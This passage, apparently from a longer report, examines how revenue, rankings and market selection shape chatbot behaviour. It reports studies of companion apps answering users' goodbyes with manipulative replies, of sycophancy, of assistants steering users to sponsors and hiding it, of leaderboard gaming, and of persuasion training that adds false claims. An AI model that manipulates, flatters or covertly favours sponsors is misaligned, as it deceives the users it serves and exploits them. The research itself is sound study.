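People can also come to depend on a chatbot without believing anything false. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a randomised trial of this in March 2025. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, some by typing and others by talking to one of two voices. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. At the end, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Voice seemed to have some advantages over text, but these were smaller among heavy users.

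However, participants chose how much time to spend, and lonely people may simply have chatted more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, have a more direct interest in long conversations because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In three collections of real conversations, 11 to 23 per cent of the conversations contained a goodbye, and longer ones were more likely to have one. A company can therefore detect when many of its keenest users are about to leave.

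The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, and repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or pretended to hold the user back by the arm.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
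| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37 per cent, which leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it would lower the average to 31 per cent. They take this contrast to suggest that an app's purpose affects how it treats people who want to leave, though a single wellness app is weak evidence. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five apps, even though its developers had used a model that predicts whether an answer will keep users talking. The audit doesn't show whether clingy replies come from training on engagement, from instructions or from characters that users wrote to be dramatic.

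To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and then receive one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

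Enjoyment explained very little of this. Statistical tests suggested that anger was one reason people sent more messages after all five kinds of manipulation, and that curiosity was a reason after the "one more thing" message. Many people also answered out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they were leaving. A system that measured success by counting messages would count these replies as successes, even when the person was irritated.

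The participants had agreed to a paid session and said goodbye when the software prompted them to, so they may have been more willing to keep chatting than users who need to leave. An extra minute or so of chat is also weak evidence of loyalty. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and speak badly of it. A company might notice the damage if it tracked whether users came back as well as how long they stayed. Some lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly.

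### The campaign for GPT-4o

The protests that preceded GPT-4o's return in August 2025, some under the hashtag #keep4o, show attachment on a larger scale. Just before the model's final retirement, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it daily, but that could have been several hundred thousand people. They were mostly paying customers, which gives a company good reason to listen to them.

Users disagreed about which model was sycophantic, so the campaign can't simply be read as a demand for sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between July and December 2025. One user complained that GPT-4o had convinced people they were geniuses, while another said GPT-5 agreed with everything. A third remembered the April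 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective and thought the flattery began after May, although OpenAI had released its most notorious update in late April and withdrawn it within days.

Many of the people in these discussions disliked flattery and had ways to detect it. Some tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, and others put the same question to a rival chatbot. But some users who were isolated, or dealing with trauma or mental illness, sought affirming answers and valued them as emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. They found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so we can't tell from them how many users hold either view. An answer can also comfort someone and still be bad for them. Some users worried about people withdrawing from friends because ChatGPT always took their side.

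OpenAI's later models have settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which might satisfy some of GPT-4o's admirers without much harm. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, replies that took people's side affected how they judged their own quarrels, but a friendly tone made no detectable difference. However, the researchers kept tone and agreement separate by having GPT-4o prepare warm and neutral versions of each reply in advance, with the same content. A developer who trains a chatbot on the approval of people who miss GPT-4o may find that warmth and agreement increase together.

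## How revenue, rankings and rivals decide which AI systems spread

A developer can keep a model running, and train the next one, only if somebody pays. Sources of revenue therefore exert selection pressure, meaning that they make variants with certain traits spread more than others. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources: consumer subscriptions, advertising, business contracts, and fees for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. A chatbot that earns well from one of these sources may earn little from another.

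### What each way of earning rewards

An AI company profits from a subscription when the customer renews it. Since the fee is fixed, every extra answer costs the company money, so it earns the most from a subscriber who gets what she needs quickly and keeps paying. She can check some answers herself, such as a recipe she cooks, but she may never learn that a summary left out the main point. Renewals therefore reward the company for answers that seem good to her, including any flattery she likes.

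Advertising earns money from users' attention and purchases. The advertisers who pay for it can count clicks and sales but have no particular reason to care whether the answer above the ad was right. Users might care, but they aren't paying, so their main way to apply pressure is to leave.

Companies that charge per token, a chunk of text usually a bit shorter than a word, earn more when customers use their models more. Those customers are mostly software developers, who can run several models on the same tasks and compare the results. They have more trouble telling whether a model needed all the tokens it used, especially if it reasons at length before answering and they can't see the full reasoning. Competition on price limits how much padding they will accept.

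Business contracts reward reliable work, because mistakes cost the buyer money. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had invented, according to *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A large firm can also count how many problems a chatbot resolves. But a firm might be satisfied with a chatbot that makes customers give up on their complaints.

Suppose a woman's washing machine shows an error code. One version of an assistant tells her to clean the filter and explains how in 300 tokens. Another gives the same advice after ten replies totalling 6,000 tokens, in which it asks about the noise, the machine's age and whether she has thought of replacing it. Running the assistant costs $2 per million tokens. She has a 90 per cent chance of still being a customer next month after the short answer, and 88 per cent after the long conversation, which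 she finds slightly tiresome.

The table adds the company's earnings from this conversation, after running costs, to its expected earnings from her next month. A month of her use is worth $20 under the subscription and 50 cents under the other schemes. With advertising, each reply has one ad under it, she clicks on one ad in a thousand, and each click earns $4.

| Scheme | Short answer | Long conversation |
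|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $20 a month | $18.00 | $17.59 |
| Contract, $1 per solved problem | $1.45 | $1.43 |
| Advertising, $4 per click | 45.3 cents | 46.8 cents |
| Tokens, $10 per million | 45.2 cents | 48.8 cents |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the ranking depends on how much the company would lose if she left. With advertising, the long conversation earns about 2.5 cents more immediately but lowers her chance of staying by 2 percentage points. If a month of her use were worth more than about $1.23, the short answer would be the better choice even for a company that relies on ads. In August 2026, OpenAI's advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar per user per year, although many of them had not yet seen an ad.

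Advertising can also reward better answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a platform with an ad-supported plan and a premium one, points out that a more capable assistant better understands what a shopper needs, which helps the platform choose a relevant ad. But the more useful the assistant is, the more the user loses when ads get in the way. Improving the ad-supported plan may also reduce what other people will pay to avoid ads, so the platform has some reason to keep that plan less capable.

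O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, argues that a company's revenue model is a better guide to the harm it will do than the technical abilities of its products. His main evidence comes from Amazon, where shoppers kept clicking the top results after ads had taken many of those positions. The most-clicked ads cost on average 17 per cent more than the results Amazon's own ranking would have favoured, and ranked 33 per cent lower. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data and that it clearly marks ads as sponsored.

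### Advertising in assistants

Altman once said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and was offering them in 89 countries by 21 October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then. An analyst cited in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* estimated that about 60,000 were active in early October, so many advertisers seem to have tried it and stopped.

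The ads appear on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Someone planning a dinner might see an ad for a grocery delivery service beneath the recipe. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes to be under 18, or next to subjects such as health and politics. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Advertisers pay per view or per click, and Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

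Many advertisers want better evidence that ChatGPT ads work before they spend more. In October OpenAI added more ways to connect ads to later sales and began piloting tests that use geographic areas to measure how many sales the ads cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. Better measurement shifts the reward from attention towards purchases, which gives OpenAI more reason to favour conversations that end in a purchase over long, idle ones. The company is also trying out ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a prompt, Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*. It has been testing agents sponsored by businesses since September, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

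OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will be separate and clearly labelled, that they will not influence answers, and that advertisers will not see conversations. It also repeats that the company does not optimise for time spent, and promises to put trust ahead of revenue. Outsiders can check the labels, which AdExchanger reports have become less conspicuous. Earlier ads had a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, while later ones had no box and a label to one side. OpenAI responded that people shouldn't have to guess what is an ad.

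The promise about answers is much harder to check from outside, because nobody can see how ChatGPT would have answered if OpenAI had no advertisers. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those are the company's own measures, and people could keep trusting an assistant whose answers had become biased.

Other companies also sell ads around AI answers. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above search results. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to them on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that Google uses both the query and the generated answer to serve these ads, and that Microsoft uses signals from conversations.

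### What happens if ads reach the answers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much the separation matters. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to choose them.

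People who suspected a bias then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, and anyone who suspected no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
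| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20 per cent. Moving from search to chat made no clear difference, but persuasion had a very large effect, which the warning and labels did not significantly reduce. Ads in ChatGPT should have effects more like those in the first two rows if OpenAI keeps its promise, but labels might not protect users much if it doesn't.

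The chatbots seem to have persuaded people partly by running down the unsponsored books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the unsponsored ones or described them perfunctorily. This is only a correlation, because the experiment left the choice of tactics to the models. The stakes were also low, since only about a third of participants preferred their book to a dollar in cash. People may be harder to persuade when they are spending their own money on something expensive, such as a sofa.

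Wu and colleagues tested how readily models favour a sponsor by setting up 23 of them as flight-booking assistants. Their instructions suggested, but didn't require, giving priority to certain airlines. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent).

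A model that behaved well on one test could behave badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98 per cent of the relevant cases. A company wanting to run ads inside answers would have to test its own model for each kind of conflict.

Users can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations with little effort. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test and found that adding a short request for a table cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table puts the prices next to each other, which makes a bad deal hard to overlook. But users have to think of asking, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, fewer than a quarter of those the chatbot was openly trying to persuade noticed any bias.

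Both teams told the models to favour sponsors, so the experiments show what a company could gain by giving such instructions and how few of its users would notice. They don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour sponsors.

### Leaderboards as selectors

Before paying for a model, customers often look at how it ranks. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how the votes feed into an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected chance that A wins is

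1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A system with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. This prediction uses the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modelling, on a different scale.

Hiding the models' names stops voters from favouring a famous brand, and a steady supply of new prompts keeps developers from simply memorising the test, but they can still learn what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

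Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck in the voting moves each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. That would make an even match look like a 53 per cent chance of winning, which can be enough to change a model's rank when scores are close. This error fades as the published model collects new votes. But if the versions do differ in how well they please voters, the winner keeps its advantage.

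*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that access to Arena data helped models do better on the Arena. Even limited extra data produced relative gains of up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kinds of prompts. A gain of that size would take a win rate from 20 to about 42 per cent. Closed models from large companies appeared in more comparisons than open ones, and the site removed fewer of them, so their developers got more of this data.

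The Llama 4 launch in April 2025 made the problem public. Meta advertised a second-place rating for an "experimental" chat version of its Maverick model, which wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. The downloadable version was different, and it ranked around 32nd when the site's operators tested it. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences, and they tightened their rules.

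The operators rejected much of the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They said that any company was welcome to submit more models for testing, that companies submitting fewer were not being treated unfairly, and that some of the paper's figures were wrong. The site has since changed its default ranking to adjust for length and formatting. This should reduce the reward for long answers and bullet points, but it can't remove the reward for agreeable opinions.

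*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model does long and consequential work. This is slightly overstated, because voters can often tell whether code runs or a translation makes sense. But the conclusion is fair for questions whose answers voters can't check, such as the moral and interpersonal ones on which the Arena's voters tended to reward agreement with wrong claims.

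### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether training a model to beat rivals for an audience's approval makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stick to the facts.

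For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the majority's choice. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles for false or misleading claims.

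The gain is how far above 50 per cent the model trained with text feedback scored in direct contests with its original version. The last two columns give the share of messages containing misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Setting and model | Gain, points | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
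| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six rows. The same training raised the share of populist campaign statements from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama, and both models' social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

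The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater and larger than this. It expresses harms as relative increases, so Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent is reported as a rise of 188.6 per cent. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, although these come from different training methods. The method that produced the larger sales gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. In Qwen's sales results, about four more pitches in a thousand were misleading, with almost no gain in sales.

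The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When the descriptions gave age, sex, education and income instead of a life story, training still increased misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In the one comparison El and Zou ran with real people, participants chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, which is close to the gain in simulation. This supports the claim that training with simulated customers can improve a model's ability to sell. It doesn't show that real people would reward the false claims, because they may have preferred the descriptions for other reasons.

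Simulated audiences also react only once, before they could experience any consequences. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not say so. A simulated customer can't receive the product, return it and leave an angry review, and a simulated voter can't hear an opponent's reply. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish invented facts, which might reduce the effect. The simulation best fits markets where people decide quickly and rarely find out if they were misled.

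### When rivalry helps users

Economists usually expect competition to protect customers, since a company that serves them badly will lose them to a rival. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which competition protects users even if every available assistant's interests differ from theirs. Its central assumption is that some weighted average of the developers' interests is close to the user's own, so the developers' biases roughly cancel out.

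Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy laptop X, buy laptop Y or keep her old one. Two shopping assistants both take her benefit into account, but the company behind one earns a commission worth 2 on laptop X, and the company behind the other earns the same on laptop Y.

| Option | Her benefit | Company paid by X | Company paid by Y | Average of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy X | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
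| Buy Y | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Keep the old one | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The commissions on X and Y cancel out when averaged across the two companies, so X leads by one point both in the user's own benefit and in the companies' average. Each company also has a reason to point out what the other would leave out. Collina and colleagues prove that under such conditions, a user who consults several assistants and reasons well from what they tell her can do about as well as she would with a single assistant that fully shared her interests. They prove a similar result for a user who tries the assistants for a while and then keeps the one that serves her best.

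But she would be better off keeping her old laptop, and no weighting of these two companies reflects that, because both earn money only when she buys. Adding more companies helps if their biases differ, but not with a bias they all share, such as one that comes from earning money the same way. If every free assistant depended on ads, a user could compare their answers to offset bias about which brand to buy, but not about whether to buy at all. An assistant funded by subscriptions would add a different interest.

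The result also requires users who can tell which assistant served them well. After a month of use, people can probably judge an assistant's recipes but may not be able to judge its pension advice. The theory and *Moloch's Bargain* differ most on this point. Collina and colleagues' users learn from what they hear and can compare sources, while El and Zou's audiences pick whichever of two messages appeals to them more.

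### AI agents as buyers

People have started to let software do some of this judging. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23 per cent of American consumers made a purchase with AI help in December 2025. A person presumably still made the final choice in most cases, but an AI agent can compare products and place the order itself. El and Zou point out that their simulated customers would be a realistic test if agents did the buying, because a seller's model would then be writing for another model.

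An AI agent has biases of its own as a buyer, though it could still be better than a person because it can read every review and doesn't get tired. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between items, such as consumer products and academic papers, based on descriptions written by people or by language models. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did, so better descriptions, at least by human standards, can't fully explain the preference.

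Such a bias would give sellers a reason to have AI write their descriptions even if human customers didn't like them any better. A small shop that still wrote its own would lose sales even though its goods had not become worse. And if the new descriptions ended up in training data, later models would be trained on even more text of the kind that earlier ones preferred.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested agents in a mock online shop with randomised layouts and labels. An item's position on the page strongly affected the agents' choices, though different models favoured different positions. They also tended to avoid products tagged as sponsored and to favour those endorsed by the platform. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite response to ads in their booking assistants, whose instructions came from a company with something to sell. Who instructs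 the agent may therefore matter as much as which model it runs on. Advertisers are also interested in agents as an audience, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver ads to AI systems through the tools they use.

Human shoppers have odd habits too, but their habits differ and partly cancel out. If a million people hand their shopping to agents that run on the same model, their purchases all reflect the same habits. A seller who discovers that the model favours a certain phrase can win a large share of the market by adding it to a product listing, until the developer changes the model or customers start returning the product.

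## Markets as a selection process

If users leave a blunt chatbot for a flattering one, the average answer people read becomes more flattering, even if neither company changes its model. Biologists call this kind of change "selection". Their theory doesn't depend on genes, so economists have been able to apply it to companies, and AI researchers have begun to test it on language models.

### What selection acts on

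The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Members of a population differ (variation). Some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential success). Offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). If all three hold, the population will evolve.

These conditions are easy to meet. Lewontin pointed out that traits can be inherited through culture instead of genes, and that the population can consist of molecules, cells or whole species. Its members don't have to compete for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. Likewise, a chatbot can lose market share without losing users if its rivals grow faster.

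*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions for evolution by selection when people use them widely. The agents differ because they run on different models and prompts. Traits pass from earlier models to later ones, and between agents through the text they exchange. Users and companies favour the agents that do their jobs well. This is plausible, but there are several candidates for what evolves.

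| Candidate | Variation | Heredity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models differ in training and size | Developers copy the weights or train them further | More use, or more models built on them |
| Prompts | Companies write different standing instructions | People copy and edit the text | More agents running on the prompt |
| Training recipes | Teams choose different data and rewards | Teams reuse a recipe, and rivals imitate it | More models trained that way |
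| Products | Apps differ in tone, price and features | New versions keep most features, and rivals copy some | More users or revenue |
| Firms | Companies differ in habits and sources of income | Habits persist, and staff take some to new employers | Growth and survival |

Firms fit the conditions for selection least well because they mostly grow rather than reproduce. An analyst can get around this by tracking each firm's market share, treating each customer as one member of the population.

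Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which leaves copies of itself, from the interactor, which *Units and Levels of Selection* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an entity that interacts with its environment as a whole. Users deal with the product as a whole, so the product is the interactor, and the weights, prompts and recipes behind it are replicators. A customer who cancels because the app is slow therefore makes the model inside it less successful, even if its answers were good. A trait can also persist after the weights that first had it are replaced. For example, OpenAI's later models have settings for the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

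Selection can also favour opposite things at different levels. Lewontin's examples include a variant in the mould *Aspergillus* that multiplies faster than the normal type inside a cell, but kills any mould that has only the variant. A prompt that keeps people chatting might cause a similar problem for a company. The prompt could win repeated A/B tests and spread to all of the company's products, and the company could then lose customers to a rival whose chatbot wastes less of their time.

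### Success without foresight

A company can profit from a trait without knowing that the trait is the reason. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can do without the common assumption that firms choose whatever maximises their profits, because nobody can make that choice when the future is uncertain. A firm's survival depends on whether it makes a profit, whatever its owners intended.

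Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict that everyone still travelling after a while will be on it. If the petrol then moves to a different road, the traffic will move too, though no traveller has changed course. Alchian described the survivors as "adopted" by their environment, though they may look as if they had adapted to it.

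If fifty start-ups each chose their chatbot's tone at random, and subscribers renewed more often with the flattering chatbots, the start-ups that made them would have more money for a second version. Someone who knew what made people renew could predict the typical tone of the surviving chatbots, even if none of the founders had thought about flattery.

In Alchian's argument, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, so survivors need not be the best possible. The fastest runner wins a race even if everybody is loafing. A firm may also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel: two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early leader loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So before crediting a chatbot's survival to its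 honesty or charm, one would need to know how many similar chatbots had launched and failed.

Profit is also an unreliable test of which AI companies survive, because they can run for years on investors' money. During that time, selection favours whatever persuades investors, such as high figures for time spent in the product.

Alchian expected firms to copy what successful firms had in common rather than act at random, and sometimes to improve by accident when they copied imperfectly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. But imitators often can't tell which trait produced the success. If the most popular chatbot is also the most flattering, rivals may copy the flattery even if users chose it for its speed.

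*One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation have claimed Alchian's article for their side. Milton Friedman used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, arguing that competition would produce the same result however firms made their decisions. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this claim in his doctoral work with simple models of an evolving industry. Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions he hadn't mentioned.

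Winter later developed a fuller theory with Richard Nelson. *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) treats a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, as the main unit of analysis. Routines persist because they contain a lot of unwritten know-how, which also makes them hard to copy exactly. When a firm does badly, it searches for better routines, and this search plays the part of mutation. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink.

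An AI company's way of deciding whether to release a model is a routine in this sense. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had to change this routine as well as the model, because otherwise the next model could have been released with the same problem. A rival could copy the new sycophancy test from OpenAI's public account, but would find it harder to copy the judgement of staff who notice when a good test score looks wrong.

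### The Price equation

The average flattery in a market can rise because flattering assistants gain users or because developers make their assistants more flattering. The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two. Let z be the share of an assistant's answers that flatter the user, and z′ the share in its next version. Fitness, the rate at which a variant is retained or copied, is here the factor f by which the assistant's use grows. Dividing f by the average growth factor gives relative fitness, w. Then

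change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of (z′ − z)

where the last average uses the assistants' new market shares. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in a few lines of algebra. It makes no assumption about why some assistants grow faster.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. It is positive if assistants that flatter more also tend to grow faster, and zero if growth has no linear relation to flattery or if all the assistants flatter equally. Here it equals the average of each assistant's w times its z, minus the average of z. The other part, the transmission term, covers every difference between an assistant and its next version, whether deliberate or accidental.

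Suppose three assistants start with equal shares of the market.

| Assistant | Answers that flatter | Growth factor | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.0 | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| B | 30% | 1.1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 50% | 1.2 | 33.3% | 36.4% |

If no developer changes its assistant, the transmission term is zero and selection raises the average rate of flattery from 30 to 31.2 per cent. If every developer instead cuts its assistant's rate by 5 percentage points, the average falls to 26.2 per cent. An observer who saw only this fall might conclude that users had turned against flattery, even though the most flattering assistant was still growing fastest.

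Suppose instead that the developers imitate the market leader, so that each assistant's next version moves halfway to C's 50 per cent. A goes from 10 to 30, B goes from 30 to 40, and C stays at 50. The transmission term is then 9.4 points, and the average rises to 40.6 per cent. With the same growth factors, selection alone would need ten rounds to reach that average. It could never raise the average above 50 per cent, because it only changes the shares of assistants that already exist.

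The selection term doesn't show what users want. C may have grown because it was faster or cheaper, in which case its flattery would have spread even if users slightly disliked it.

If z is the growth factor itself and versions don't change, the equation becomes a form of Fisher's theorem, which Harris uses to show that average fitness can't fall:

change in average f = variance of f / average f

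In the example, the average growth factor rises from 1.1 to about 1.106. The typical user now has a faster-growing assistant, but not necessarily a more useful one. Harris also shows that the guarantee no longer holds once offspring can differ from their parents, as new versions of AI systems usually do.

### A market run on arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market where they could observe both parts of this process. The sellers were 20 agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, unlike in *Moloch's Bargain*, where training changed them.

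Each run had 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each time. An agent started with 1,000 units of play money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. What happened next depended on the market:

- In the accuracy market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and tokens were free.
- In the token market, an agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote, and wrong answers were free.

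An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers' software then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts had access to the payment rule. The agents also got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds so, like Alchian's travellers, they couldn't plan for the conditions that determined which of them survived.

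Tokens in this market are a cost to the seller, as they are under a fixed subscription, and not a source of income.

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An average agent in the accuracy market got 37 per cent of answers correct and lost about 215 units a round. An average agent in the token market used 309 tokens per answer and lost about 209 units a round. Either would typically go bankrupt in the fifth round.

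Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents picked at random. The team ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
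| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Prompts in the accuracy market came to include instructions like "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, agents ended up with prompts like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Even with these prompts, an average answer of 160 tokens lost the seller 60 units, so there was still pressure to give shorter answers.

The token market also lost most of its variety. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from just one of the original 20, which never happened in the neutral condition. On average, the largest group of agents descended from the same original made up 93 per cent of the final agents in the token market, 47 per cent in the accuracy market and 32 per cent in the neutral condition.

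### What the neutral condition adds

A model asked to rewrite a prompt may change it in a particular direction. Claude might, for instance, tend to add instructions to be careful, which would raise accuracy even if the market rewarded nothing. In the Price equation, this would be a transmission effect. The neutral condition helps to detect it because it removes prompts at random, so the selection term is zero on average.

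Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points. Pilgrim and colleagues had only ten runs and corrected for the number of tests, so they couldn't rule out chance. The rise could also have come from a bias in the rewriting. Compared with the neutral condition, accuracy ended significantly higher in the accuracy market, and both accuracy and the number of tokens ended significantly lower in the token market. The researchers therefore attribute these three changes to selection. They don't attribute the rise in tokens in the accuracy market to selection, because the difference from the neutral condition could be chance.

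The neutral condition replaced two agents a round, whereas the accuracy market replaced 0.74 on average, so prompts in the accuracy market were rewritten fewer times and any bias had less opportunity to build up. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 29 points from the accuracy market's 57-point rise and credit the rest to selection. The fall in the token market is the clearer result, since selection had to overcome any push towards longer and more accurate answers.

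### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

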